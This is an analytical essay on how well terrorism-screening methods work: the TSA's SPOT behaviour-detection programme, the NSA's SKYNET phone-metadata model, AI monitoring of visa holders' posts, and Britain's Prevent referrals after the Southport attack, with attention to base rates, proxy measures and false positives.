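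In 2008 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, concluded that the link between outward signs and mental states was strongest for simple emotions and weak for deception. It found no scientific support for detecting terrorist intentions from such signs.

GAO reviewed four meta-analyses, which pooled the results of more than 400 studies over 60 years. In these studies, people detected deception at or slightly above chance, averaging 54% accuracy. If an observer is right 54% of the time about both liars and honest people, he suspects 54% of the liars and 46% of the honest people. His suspicion therefore raises the odds that someone is lying by only about 17%.

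One of the meta-analyses, from 2006, found that people trained in fields such as law enforcement were no better at detecting lies than anyone else. Another, from 2011, found only weak links between deception and fidgeting, shifts in posture or a lack of eye contact. A separate meta-analysis from 2007 found that liars move their hands and feet less, although people expect the opposite.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department, objected that this research was not about airports. GAO replied that some of the studies involved high stakes, such as police interviews with an accused murderer. DHS was right that judging whether a statement is true differs from watching a queue, so the 54% figure does not estimate SPOT's accuracy. But the airport task was probably no easier, since officers had only seconds to watch each passenger.

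GAO found one small 2010 study of a similar airport programme in another country. Passengers whom officers selected for their behaviour were more likely to be sent for further questioning than passengers selected at random. When the researchers compared the first group with passengers who had similar physical attributes, the difference disappeared. They concluded that the original result was due more to profiling than to behaviour.

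DHS also argued that SPOT officers did not try to identify liars or terrorists, but only looked for fear and stress and sent passengers who showed either for closer screening. This claim is more modest, but terrorists would still have to look more stressed than other passengers for SPOT to catch more of them than random searches would.

### What the arrests were for

The TSA had no count of terrorists caught, so it tracked arrests and prohibited items. GAO called these "proxy measures". The table shows the TSA's figures for SPOT's early years beside those GAO published in 2013 for 49 airports.

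| | May 2004 to August 2008 | Fiscal years 2011 and 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to referral screening | 151,943 | about 61,000 |
| Referred to police | 14,104 | about 8,700 |
| Arrested | 1,083 | 365 |
| Arrests as a share of referrals | 0.7% | 0.6% |

More than 99% of the people SPOT selected were therefore not arrested. Most flags are wrong when the target is rare, so this alone is not a strong objection. The reasons for the arrests are a larger problem. Of the 1,083 people arrested in the earlier period, 427 were in the country illegally, 209 had outstanding warrants, 166 had fraudulent documents and 125 had suspected drugs. Most of the others fell into a miscellaneous group that included drunkenness, theft and domestic violence.

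TSA officials did not identify a direct link to terrorism in any of these cases, and they told GAO they did not know whether SPOT had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist. GAO considered the later arrest records too unreliable to break down by offence. In 2013 officials said air marshals had passed 50 to 60 SPOT referrals to other agencies to check for ties to terrorism, but the TSA rarely, if ever, learned the results.

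SPOT may also have missed some terrorists. GAO traced the travel of people allegedly involved in six terrorist plots and found that at least 16 of them had passed through SPOT airports, a total of at least 23 times. One flew from Newark to Pakistan in August 2008 for terrorist training and later pleaded guilty to supporting al-Qaeda. These trips are weak evidence against SPOT, partly because someone flying to a training camp has less to fear at a checkpoint than someone carrying a bomb. GAO also could not confirm that officers were on duty at the checkpoints at the time, and SPOT's database lacked the names needed to show whether officers had referred any of the 16.

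GAO suggested looking for checkpoint video of such people so that researchers could study the behaviour of actual terrorists. The TSA looked into this and, according to GAO, found in 2012 that most checkpoints had too few well-placed cameras and that the picture quality was too low.

### The 2011 comparison with random selection

DHS hired a contractor in 2007 to test whether SPOT worked. The study, published in April 2011, compared 23,265 passengers selected by SPOT with 71,589 selected at random, at 43 airports over 11 months. It counted passengers as "high-risk" if they had fraudulent documents, had a serious prohibited or illegal item, or were arrested. The study found that SPOT was 4 to 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on which outcome it used.

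GAO's most serious objection concerned the arrests. Suppose a passenger needs 4 points to be searched and 6 for a call to the police (the real thresholds are secret). A passenger selected by SPOT begins the search with at least 4 points, so they need at most 2 more for a police call. A passenger selected at random may begin with none and need all 6. Officers therefore called the police far more often for the SPOT group. Without a police call, a randomly selected passenger's outstanding warrant would probably have gone unnoticed.

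The reasons for the arrests fit this explanation. Every arrested passenger in the random group had fraudulent documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item. Most arrests in the SPOT group were for something else, such as a warrant, public drunkenness or disorderly conduct.

This objection doesn't apply to the documents and items themselves, because officers could find those without calling the police. But the officers knew how each passenger had been selected and may have searched the random group less carefully. The two groups also travelled at different times, and the mix of passengers changes with the season. The TSA collected 61% of the random sample between July and September 2010, compared with 33% of the SPOT sample.

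Some officers did not select passengers at random. At one airport, they called out whatever number came to mind and picked the passenger in that position. Elsewhere, local officials excluded certain types of passengers, some of them probably low-risk, because they thought it unreasonable to search them. Excluding low-risk passengers would have made SPOT look worse by leaving a riskier comparison group. GAO concluded that the study could not show whether SPOT was effective, not that SPOT was no better than chance.

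Another part of the study, using records of 247,630 SPOT referrals, reported that 14 of 41 signs were associated with at least one high-risk outcome. GAO repeated the analysis on the full set of records and found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were more common among passengers who were not high-risk. DHS called GAO's methods misleading. GAO replied that it had first reproduced the contractor's method and then extended it.

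Neither count is reliable. The database had room for only eight behaviours per passenger, and it contained only people whom officers had already referred. The second limit can make a useful sign look harmful, because a passenger who didn't show that sign must have shown others to reach the threshold for referral, and those may have been better predictors.

Even if the study's highest figure were right, SPOT would have caught very few of the people it was looking for. If high-risk passengers were 52 times as common among those selected as among all passengers, then a high-risk passenger was 52 times as likely as the average passenger to be selected. But between 2004 and 2008 officers referred only about one in every 13,000 passengers who boarded at SPOT airports, so SPOT would have selected about 0.4% of high-risk passengers. If it selected terrorists at the same rate, it would have had about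 a 91% chance of missing them on all 23 of the trips that GAO traced.

### Can a common crime validate a detector of a rare one?

A 2008 report for the Defense Department by JASON, a group of scientific advisers, criticised studies that treat catching drug smugglers or people with warrants as equivalent to catching terrorists. Suppose 1,000,000 passengers include 1,000 smugglers and one terrorist, and officers select 1,000 passengers and find 10 smugglers. Random selection would find one on average, so the officers are ten times as good as chance at finding smugglers, but this result doesn't show whether they are better than chance at finding terrorists.

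If the terrorist is as nervous as the smugglers, he has a 1% chance of being selected. If he is no more nervous than the average passenger, he has a 0.1% chance, and if he is unusually calm, his chance is lower still. In all three cases, the officers' records would almost certainly show 1,000 people selected, including 10 smugglers and no terrorist. More records of smugglers would improve the estimate of how well officers find smugglers, but not the estimate of how likely they are to select the terrorist.

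Applying the result to terrorists assumes that they show the same signs as smugglers. This is somewhat plausible, because both are hiding something and would suffer if caught. A customs inspector stopped one terrorist, Ahmed Ressam, because he seemed nervous. But a suicide attacker, unlike a smuggler, doesn't hope to go home afterwards, and he may have rehearsed or feel calm about what he is doing. DHS researchers reported in 2008 that they did not know whether people planning a hostile act show the same signs of deception as people who have already committed one.

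The TSA's 2012 plan for measuring performance included a measure of how well the high-risk outcomes served as "proxies of actual terrorists". The plan described this as a qualitative judgement that the agency did not expect to measure precisely, and the TSA had not begun collecting data on it.

Common crimes can still help rule out a screening method. If officers couldn't find smugglers any better than chance, there would be little reason to trust them to find terrorists. Success with smugglers is only a first step, though, and DHS described the 2011 study as an initial step that was not designed to fully validate SPOT.

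### The arguments for SPOT

The rarity of terrorists explains why the TSA lacked direct evidence, but it doesn't make arrests of illegal immigrants better evidence. A defender could say that a standard of direct evidence is impossible to meet, because terrorists are too rare for anyone to test a detector on them. The TSA made a related point about deterrence, saying that it is hard to prove that a programme has put terrorists off, and GAO agreed.

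The TSA could have run some useful tests without any terrorists. It could have shown several officers the same video and checked whether they gave the same scores. It could also have sent actors through checkpoints with a stressful secret task and counted how many the officers caught. The 2012 plan proposed both tests. Actors are an imperfect substitute for terrorists too, because they know they won't die or go to prison. But they are at least trying to get something past security, and the testers know how many of them the officers missed.

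A better argument for SPOT is that it didn't depend on recognising a particular weapon. A terrorist can evade a metal detector by switching to a bomb without metal. The TSA introduced SPOT partly to deter terrorists who might exploit the agency's focus on prohibited items. If an attacker's nervousness shows whatever he is carrying, behaviour detection could help against weapons nobody has thought of yet.

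This advantage is smaller than it seems. SPOT sent suspicious passengers to a search, but the searchers might not recognise the new weapon. They would then have to rely mainly on the attacker's behaviour during the search or his answers to questions, and might still let him through. A terrorist group could also use test flights to find a member who stays calm, since a passenger would almost certainly notice a 13-minute search.

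DHS also argued that SPOT was one of several layers of security and that removing one layer might weaken the others. GAO replied that nobody knew how much SPOT contributed, and that the TSA had dropped ineffective equipment before.

### When arrests become the goal

Counting arrests also affected how people ran the programme. In January 2010 the TSA finished an internal investigation at Newark airport into whether managers had set quotas for referrals. According to GAO, the investigators found no evidence of a quota, but many officers believed that more referrals led to promotion. Most of them complained that their managers cared only about increasing referrals and calls to the police. The investigators also concluded that one manager had directed some profiling by race or nationality, and the TSA fired him.

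In 2012 officers in Boston accused colleagues of profiling passengers to raise the number of police referrals. The DHS inspector general found no indication of racial profiling to meet quotas, but found evidence of "appearance profiling". During the investigation, the Secretary of Homeland Security told the TSA to make clear to supervisors that appraisals should not depend on high referral numbers or arrest rates.

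Illegal immigration was the most common reason for arrest, so an officer who wanted more arrests would do better to look for people who seemed foreign than for people who seemed frightened. Arrests would rise even if the officer became worse at finding terrorists.

Federal prosecutors similarly counted immigration offences, marriage fraud and drug trafficking as anti-terrorism cases without evidence of a link to terrorism. The Justice Department's inspector general reported this in a February 2007 audit of the department's terrorism figures, which found that most of those it checked were inaccurate. Some of the cases came from Operation Tarmac, in which the authorities arrested airport workers who had used false papers to get their jobs. The office that compiled the figures defended counting these cases, saying the operation was meant to prevent terrorism. The auditors thought a case should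 count only if the defendant had some reasonable link to terrorism.

### The end of the programme

In 2013 GAO recommended that DHS limit SPOT's funding until the TSA had valid evidence that the signs worked. DHS disagreed, but in 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from the TSA's headquarters budget until the agency submitted its evidence. The TSA ended the standalone programme in fiscal year 2017 and moved about 2,660 officers into ordinary screening jobs. Officials told GAO that its recommendation was one of several reasons for the earlier cuts in officer numbers.

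The TSA kept a shorter list of 36 signs and gave GAO 178 sources to support it. GAO found that 175 of the sources provided no valid evidence for any specific sign, and that the other three supported eight of the 36.

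## Phone records as a sign of terrorism in the SKYNET programme

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the American government, ran a programme called SKYNET that tried to find al-Qaeda couriers from their phone records. Couriers carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders, so following one could lead to them. The NSA had slightly more data to work with than the TSA, which had no recordings of known terrorists on which to test its signs of stress.

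The main public evidence about SKYNET is two sets of top-secret slides leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The news site The Intercept published them in May 2015 as *SKYNET: Courier Detection via Machine Learning* and *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics*. The first set, from June 2012, describes an experiment, and the second describes the wider programme. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* points out that outsiders don't know whether the NSA later refined these methods or dropped them.

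### From phone records to a score

The NSA obtained bulk call records from Pakistan's major phone companies. The records contained metadata, such as which numbers a phone was in contact with and where it was at the time, but not the content of calls. The experiment covered about 55 million phones that the NSA had seen in Pakistan but not outside Pakistan and Afghanistan.

Analysts turned each phone's records into 80 features describing its travel, contacts and daily routine. One feature was the number of cells (the areas that phone masts serve) in which the phone had appeared. Couriers' phones appeared in more cells than a typical phone did. The second set of slides gives examples from the wider programme. Analysts wanted to know who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and whom the traveller called on arrival. They also looked for phones that only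 received calls, that often went dead, or whose owners kept swapping SIM cards or handsets. Each of these has innocent explanations, such as a shortage of money or a bad battery, so the analysts looked for combinations.

The NSA tried two ways of combining the features into a score. The simpler one averaged the known couriers' features and scored every other phone by how close its features were to that average. The other was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort phones by a series of questions about their features. The forest combines the trees' results into a score.

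The table gives the main results from the courier slides. "Already watched" means that the NSA had previously chosen the phone for surveillance.

| Method | Ordinary phones flagged when the method misses half the couriers | Already watched, in top 500 | Already watched, in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Closeness to the average courier, all features | 20% | not given | not given |
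| Random forest | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest with extra training examples | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

### Testing on seven couriers

The random forest's error rates look impressive, but the analysts had very few couriers from which to calculate them. The test worked like this:

1. The analysts started with seven pairs of identifiers, each made up of a phone number and a SIM card's identity, that belonged to known couriers.
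2. They drew 100,000 other Pakistani phones at random and assumed that none of them belonged to a courier.
3. They set one courier pair aside and trained the model to tell the other six from ordinary phones.
4. They scored the pair they had set aside, then repeated the process for each of the seven.
5. They set the threshold at which the model missed half the couriers, and counted how many ordinary phones scored above it.

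This is leave-one-out cross-validation, a normal way to make the most of scarce data. The assumption in the second step also does little harm, because even if Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, a random draw of 100,000 phones out of 55 million would include only about two of theirs.

Seven cases are too few to estimate reliably what share of couriers the model would find. It found about half of them, which means three or four. If it found four, a standard 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 18% to 90%, even if the seven were a random sample of all couriers. The seven pairs may also represent fewer than seven people, because a courier who changes his SIM card can appear twice. The test would then be too easy, since the model would have trained on one of his pairs before looking for the other.

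However, the intelligence agencies had already found these seven couriers, and may have found several on the same route or through the same contacts, so the seven were not a random sample. The test shows whether one known courier resembles the other six. A courier who took a different route or left his phone at home appeared in neither the training data nor the test. The result would have been the same whether the model could find half of such couriers or none. Adding more ordinary phones would improve the estimate of the false alarm rate, but it would not show how many of these couriers the model misses.

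To find more couriers, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile phone numbers from those reports and kept the ones with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these phones to the training data cut the false alarm rate from 0.18% to 0.008%. But the filter was circular, because it used travel to choose the examples from which the model would learn how couriers travel. It excluded any courier whose travel pattern was uninteresting. The extra examples also made the results slightly worse on another measure, which gives higher scores for ranking the couriers near the very top.

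The analysts' other evidence was the number of top-scoring phones that the NSA was already watching. With the extra examples, this was 21 of the top 500, about 33 times as many as chance would produce, and they took it as a sign that they were "on the right track". This is reasonable evidence that the model picked out people who interested the NSA, but being watched is a proxy for being a courier, much as an arrest was for the TSA. According to The Intercept (2015), the watched phones visible on one slide included some belonging to members of Pakistan's spy agency, and one whose owner the analysts described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The other 479 phones could have been discoveries or mistakes, and the analysts could not tell which from the scores.

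### The number of innocent people flagged

With 55 million phones, the first random forest would wrongly flag 0.18%, or 99,000, while missing half the couriers. The version with extra examples would wrongly flag 0.008%, or 4,400. Some people have more than one phone, so the number of people wrongly flagged would be somewhat lower.

The slides do not estimate how many couriers there were. If there were 100, each version would find 50 of them. About one flag in 2,000 would be correct in the first version, and about one in 89 in the second. The second version's false alarm rate of 0.008% is also uncertain, because it represents only eight of the 100,000 test phones.

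The 99,000 figure is an estimate of how many people would be wrongly flagged in finding half the couriers, if the unknown couriers behaved like the seven known ones. The slides contain no evidence that the NSA planned to act on that many people. Analysts looked at the top 100 and the top 500.

### Why a journalist scored so highly

According to one slide, the highest-scoring person among those who had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore was probably Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and al-Qaeda had sent him tapes to broadcast.

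The slides don't show which features raised Zaidan's score, but his job is a likely explanation. A reporter who covers militants travels to the cities where they operate, stays overnight, and calls or meets people whom the NSA is watching. Couriers do the same things for a different reason, which metadata doesn't record.

The training data gave the model little chance to learn to tell couriers from journalists. It learned to distinguish couriers from ordinary Pakistanis, most of whom travel much less. If 50 journalists in Pakistan regularly met militants, a random draw of 100,000 phones would have only about a 9% chance of including one of theirs. The model could therefore treat the travel pattern as a sign of being a courier without making more errors in the test. The analysts could have added journalists' phones as examples of innocent travel, but this would have helped only if some of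 the 80 features differed between journalists and couriers.

The NSA may not have considered Zaidan a mistake. The slide describes him as a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and lists his number in a government database of suspected terrorists, so he was probably under suspicion before SKYNET scored him. The analysts seem to have presented him as a success. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group, and the NSA declined to explain the listing. In a later interview, The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he said he had published all his interviews and never hidden himself. CPJ (2015), a press freedom group, warned that treating legitimate reporting as evidence of terrorism could discourage other journalists.

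A phone like Zaidan's could still be useful to the NSA even if its owner was not a terrorist. Bin Laden wrote in 2010 that the Americans might be tracking journalists, "especially Ahmad Zaydan of Al Jazeera", to find the people they met. But the score does not distinguish between a phone that may lead to al-Qaeda and one whose owner belongs to it.

### An unsound test or a source of leads?

The slides drew wider attention in 2016, when the technology site Ars Technica published criticism by Patrick Ball, a human rights data scientist. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* recounts Ball's warning that the model's results were "ridiculously optimistic" if the NSA had tested it on records used to train it. George Danezis, a security researcher at University College London, added that even a false positive rate of 0.18% would label thousands of innocent people as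 terrorists.

Ball's warning may apply to the ordinary phones, because the slides don't make clear whether the analysts drew fresh ones for the test. If they reused phones from the training data, the model had already learned to give those phones low scores, and the real false alarm rate would be higher than 0.18%. The warning does not apply to the couriers, because the analysts set each of them aside before testing.

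Martin Robbins, writing in *The Guardian*, questioned whether SKYNET's results had played any part in choosing targets for drone strikes. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* also says that the NSA's scores are unlikely to have selected targets by themselves, and that they were much more likely one of several sources that analysts and commanders used. The slides support this reading. The courier slides label their results "preliminary", and the second set includes a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports and decide which mattered most.

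People who feared that SKYNET's scores led to drone strikes had some grounds for it. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and The Intercept had reported from other leaked documents that metadata often helped identify drone targets. Neither shows that a SKYNET score led to a strike. Zaidan later sued the government, claiming that the programme had put him on a list of people to be killed. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed his claim as speculation because he had alleged nothing connecting SKYNET's results to such a list.

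The critics are right that the test could not show how well the model would find unknown couriers, and Robbins is right that the slides don't show what anyone did with the scores. A weak test matters less if a high score only leads an analyst to look at the phone's records again, though the score could still do harm if the analyst gives it too much weight. Just Security notes that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires armed forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, while the Pentagon's manual at the time rejected such a presumption. The Pentagon added one in 2023. Just Security also warns that relying on metadata could lead commanders to judge people by their associations instead of their actions.

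### Social media posts and support for terrorism

SKYNET's designers had too few examples of the people they wanted to find, whereas officials in a more recent American programme have defined their target too broadly. Since 2025 the government has revoked visas and tried to deport foreigners over things they have said, including on social media. In October 2025 three labour unions sued, alleging that the Departments of State and Homeland Security use AI to monitor visa holders' posts.

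In *Labour unions sue US over monitoring social media of visa holders* (Lewis, 2025), the unions say that officials have treated criticism of Israel or of American support for it, and support for Palestinians, as support for terrorism. Not all of the best-known cases started with a social media post. *Our ancient faith in liberty*, by FIRE, a free-speech group that has challenged the policy in court, describes two of them. Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student, had co-written an article asking Tufts University to sell its holdings in companies tied to Israel. Mahmoud Khalil had joined protests at Columbia University and had called Palestinian actions legitimate "armed resistance". Khalil's remark is closer to endorsing violence than Öztürk's article, but neither is practical help for a terrorist group.

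The government argues that a visa is a privilege and that foreigners do not have the same constitutional rights as citizens. A State Department spokesman told Lewis that the country had no obligation to admit people who commit "anti-American, pro-terrorist, and antisemitic hate". The government has relied on two legal provisions. One lets the secretary of state cancel a visa at any time. The other lets the government deport someone over protected speech if the secretary personally determines that it compromises a compelling foreign policy interest. Neither requires him to find that the person supported terrorism.

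This makes it hard to define a false positive. Suppose the departments trained a classifier on past decisions to revoke visas, and officers had made many of those decisions because the visa holders had criticised Israel. The classifier could predict the decisions perfectly without identifying anyone who had helped a terrorist group.

People have also changed what they say. The unions report that many of their members have stopped expressing their views, and some reporters at Stanford University's student newspaper refused to cover the war in Gaza. Someone who secretly raises money for a terrorist group can also stop posting while continuing to raise money.

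Several courts have ruled against the government, though not all:

- **Boston.** After a trial in 2025, Judge William Young ruled that the government had violated the Constitution by targeting foreigners for deportation solely because they supported Palestinians and criticised Israel. Government witnesses acknowledged that the campaign had targeted more than 5,000 protesters, as the Associated Press' *Judge warns Trump administration from changing plaintiffs immigration status* (2026) reports.
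- **Philadelphia.** In January 2026 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that Khalil had to take his case through the immigration courts first. It did not decide whether deporting him for his views would be constitutional.
- **California.** In August 2026 Judge Noël Wise ruled for the Stanford newspaper, finding that the policies violated free speech and were unconstitutionally vague (Higher Ed Dive's *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*). The government appealed, and Eakin (2026), in *9th Circ. Fast-Tracks Trump Admin's Student Speech Appeal*, reports that the appeals court has agreed to hear the case quickly.
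- **New York.** On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein allowed the unions' lawsuit to go ahead. As Clough (2026), in *Feds Can't Ax Unions' Suit Over AI Monitoring Of Noncitizens*, explains, he found that immigration law did not bar it, because the unions were not challenging any individual's deportation.

The first three cases concern what the government may do to people because of their speech, and only the unions' lawsuit directly challenges the monitoring. The Electronic Frontier Foundation represents the unions, and its *United Auto Workers v. U.S. Department of State* (2025) refers to "AI and other automated technologies", which could mean anything from a keyword search to a language model. Press accounts of the four cases don't give an error rate, explain what the software counts as support for terrorism, or report how many of the 5,000 protesters it identified, if any. The government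 may have to disclose more as the unions' case proceeds.

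## Ideology as a sign of danger in Britain's Prevent programme

Prevent is the part of Britain's counter-terrorism strategy that is meant to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. Anyone can report a person who worries them, and police officers decide whether to take the case further. While officials in the American visa cases treated political opinions as a sign of support for terrorism, Prevent officers sometimes treated the lack of an ideology as a sign that a person was safe. Between 2019 and 2021 they closed three reports about a boy who went on to murder three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England, in July 2024. He also tried to murder eight other children and two adults.

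### How police assess a referral

The Home Office's *Prevent learning review* (2025), which examined the attacker's case, describes the process:

1. A teacher, relative or other person raises a concern. If a safeguarding officer, the council or the police think it serious enough, they fill in a referral form.
2. Counter-terrorism police check for an immediate threat and gather information from other agencies. They send the case on if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that the person is vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism. To close it, they need a reasonable belief that there is no issue for Prevent.
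3. A panel called Channel, which the local council chairs, discusses the case and decides what support to offer. Its members include police, social workers, teachers and mental health staff.

Channel is voluntary, so the person or a parent must agree to take part. According to the Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques Response to Lessons for Prevent* (2026), police have assessed more than 66,000 referrals since 2015. Channel panels have considered more than 12,850 cases, or about one in five, and over 5,700 people have accepted support.

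Ideology matters most at the second step, when officers assess the risk of terrorism. The Terrorism Act 2000 defines terrorism as the use or threat of serious violence or certain other harmful acts "for the purpose of advancing a political, religious, racial or ideological cause". The officers' assessment form had headings for ideology, grievances, capability, intent and opportunity.

When police close a case at this step, they may refer the person to another service, such as mental health care. Prevent then stops tracking what happens to the person, so it rarely learns whether closing the case was a mistake.

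### Three referrals in 17 months

The attacker was 13 at the time of the first referral. All three came from schools.

| Referral | What the school reported | Closed | Reason the police recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2019 | Exclusion from his previous school for carrying a knife; online searches for school shootings | 31 January 2020 | No counter-terrorism concerns; other agencies already involved |
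| 1 February 2021 | Social media posts that worried another pupil | 17 February 2021 | Posts not relevant to counter-terrorism |
| 26 April 2021 | Web pages about a London attack; strong interest in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, MI5 and the IRA | 10 May 2021 | No extreme views; support already in place |

In the first case, the police knew much more about him than that he had searched for school shootings. He had admitted taking a knife to his previous school ten times. In December 2019 he went back there carrying a knife and attacked a pupil with a hockey stick. He said he had planned to finish the victim off with the knife, according to the notes of a meeting that a Prevent officer attended.

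On 23 December the officer recorded that the boy had violent capabilities, wanted to harm people who he said had bullied him, and was becoming more aggressive. The officer also noted that the boy had called the "MEN" attack a good thing, probably a reference to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Under ideology, the officer wrote that it was unclear whether the boy had one.

Two officers visited him on 3 January 2020, partly to find out. He told them that a link in a news article had led him to the page about school shootings, and that he had carried weapons because of bullying. They saw no sign of extremist views. The police closed the case with no record that they had received his school search history or the results of the examination of his devices.

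The second referral concerned posts about Muammar Gaddafi, the former Libyan dictator. The police record had a different spelling of the boy's surname, and the supervisor who approved the closure could not find the first referral. The new assessment found no evidence of violent capability or intent, although the boy had attacked a pupil 14 months earlier. For the third referral, an officer seems to have reused part of the second assessment and again recorded no capability or intent.

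The reviewer, Anthony Jenkyn, found that the officers had largely followed policy but should have sent the boy to Channel after the first referral. He called the question of ideology "the central theme" in the handling of all three referrals. According to a document published by the Southport Inquiry (2025), the public inquiry into the attack, Jenkyn worked from files and could not interview the officers, and the Inquiry has since heard evidence on how much weight the officers gave to ideology.

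The Inquiry's first full report concluded that the police should have referred the Southport attacker to Channel all three times (Southport Inquiry, 2026). The Home Secretary told Parliament that the police had not considered him suitable for Channel because he had no fixed ideology (Home Office, *The Southport Inquiry*, 2026). She added that this went against the guidance at the time, but said the thresholds were unclear.

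A filing decision may also have counted in favour of closing the cases. A police intelligence unit assessed the referrals as having no "CT/DE" (counter-terrorism or domestic extremism) relevance. The unit used this term to decide what to store on a police database, partly to avoid overloading it. Jenkyn thought the Prevent officers might have misread the assessment as a judgement about the boy himself.

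### From a legal definition to a test of danger

The Terrorism Act's definition separates terrorism from other crimes, which does not require predicting which 13-year-olds will later kill. A motive can be essential to the legal definition of a crime and still be a poor indicator of who will be violent. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, but for no cause, can fall outside the definition and be as dangerous as a terrorist.

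One could defend the officers by saying that Prevent's target behaviour is terrorism, not murder in general. *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025), a review by the interim Prevent commissioner, says that no clear ideology motivated the Southport attack. On a strict reading, then, the officers correctly predicted that the boy would not become a terrorist, and the case was not a false negative.

This defence is weaker than it looks, because the guidance in force in 2019 was broader. In a letter that June, reprinted in the Home Office review, the Home Office and counter-terrorism police told Prevent staff to consider people with mixed, unclear or unstable ideologies for support in the same way as people with a consistent ideology. They included people obsessed with massacres such as school shootings in this group. They also warned staff against relying on vulnerable people to explain their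 own motives, which is roughly what the officers did on their visit.

However, the letter also quoted the legal definition at length and said it was not expanding Prevent's remit. Some readers found it ambiguous. An officer could reasonably have concluded that an obsession with massacres mattered only if it might lead to terrorism, and so gone back to looking for an ideological cause.

Cases without a clear ideology already had little chance of leading to support through Channel. According to the letter, 8% of people referred over Islamist or right-wing extremism in 2017–18 eventually received it, compared with less than 1% of those with a mixed, unstable or unclear ideology. The second group had almost 2,000 referrals, so fewer than 20 led to support. This gap doesn't prove that officers were wrong, since many people in the second group may have posed no danger.

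*The Prevent Counter-Terrorism Strategy After Southport*, a journal article, compares Southport with a similar case, the 2021 murders in Plymouth. Someone had proposed referring the Plymouth attacker to Prevent too, but he was not considered a terrorism risk because he had no clear ideological motive.

Prevent can also fail to stop attackers who have a clear ideology. Ali Harbi Ali, an Islamist, murdered the MP David Amess in 2021. According to The Week's *Prevent and the changing landscape of British extremism*, he had manipulated Prevent through "disguised compliance", meaning he pretended to cooperate. Jenkyn suspected that the Southport attacker's explanation of his internet searches might have been another example of this.

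Prevent's focus on ideology was only one reason the authorities failed to deal with the Southport attacker. The Southport Inquiry said its most important finding was that no agency took responsibility for the danger he posed to others. Police, social services and health staff kept passing the case on and excused some of his behaviour as part of his autism. The Inquiry thought Prevent was the existing scheme most likely to have dealt with the risk, though not a perfect fit.

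It is also uncertain whether Channel would have prevented the attack. The boy or his parents could have refused support, and he attacked more than three years after the police closed the last referral. Channel would at least have given several agencies a reason to look together at his violence.

### Referrals without a clear ideology

Police now record an obsession with violence separately. In April 2024, three months before the attack, Prevent introduced new categories for referrals, including "no ideology" and a fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks. In the year to September 2025, Prevent received a record 10,293 referrals, as Eastern Eye's *Children aged 11 to 15 lead extreme right-wing referrals, data shows* reports. STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high* gives these shares:

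- 56% had no identified ideology.
- 8%, or 818 referrals, involved a fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks.
- 3%, or 353 referrals, involved several ideologies with none dominant.

The first two groups together make up about 64% of referrals. The Home Office's *Prevent programme factsheet 2026* (2026) attributes the large number of referrals without an ideology to an increasingly fragmented ideological landscape, in which people at risk may have less fixed beliefs. Another possibility is that teachers refer troubled children to Prevent because they have nowhere else to get them help.

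Channel is still much less likely to adopt referrals with no identified ideology. In the year to March 2025, it adopted 17% of all referrals but only 7% of those with no identified ideology, according to ASIS International's *Prevent program referrals*. This implies that it adopted about 30% of the rest.

The pattern is similar for children. In the same year, police closed 79% of the 4,715 referrals involving children before they reached a panel. The Children's Commissioner for England, whose job is to promote children's rights, found that police closed 86% of the referrals without a clear ideology at this stage, compared with 60% of those with one.

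The low adoption rate could mean officers are rightly turning away harmless people, or it could mean they are missing dangerous ones. A random audit of closed cases could help settle this, but killings are so rare that auditors would probably have to look for later assaults or weapon-carrying instead.

### Widening Prevent or building another route

In October 2026 Kate Dixon, an official at the Department for Education, told the Southport Inquiry that the current system was "not working" for schools. She called for an expanded one (Lucas, 2026, *'Expanded' prevent system needed, says DfE boss*). The practical argument for widening Prevent is that it already has trained officers, a referral form that schools know and panels that bring the agencies together. Officers would also no longer have to decide whether a confused teenager has a real ideology before offering him help.

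However, widening it would add many cases. If Channel had adopted referrals without an ideology at the same 30% rate as other referrals in 2024–25, it would have taken on about 1,100 more people, an increase of roughly three quarters. The Home Office says the recent growth in referrals has already strained the system.

Many of the additional people brought into Prevent would be harmless. Jenkyn, who wanted officers to rely less on ideology, warned against widening Prevent to take in everyone with complex needs. About 36% of people referred in 2024–25 had at least one mental health or neurodiversity condition, most commonly autism. If officers responded to Southport by treating autism as a warning sign, they would flag many children who had never hurt anyone.

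*Prevent Learning Review* by Prevent Watch, which campaigns against the programme, calls the review's recommendations misleading. Other critics object that Prevent gathers personal information on young people who have committed no crime, shares it between agencies and can keep it for decades. Supporters can reply that a flag leads only to an offer of help, so a mistake does less harm than a wrongful arrest. A Home Office paper published by the Southport Inquiry cites similar advice to frontline staff, that it is far better to make an unnecessary referral than to miss someone who needs support. The supporters' reply is less convincing if the family sees the offer as an accusation of terrorism.

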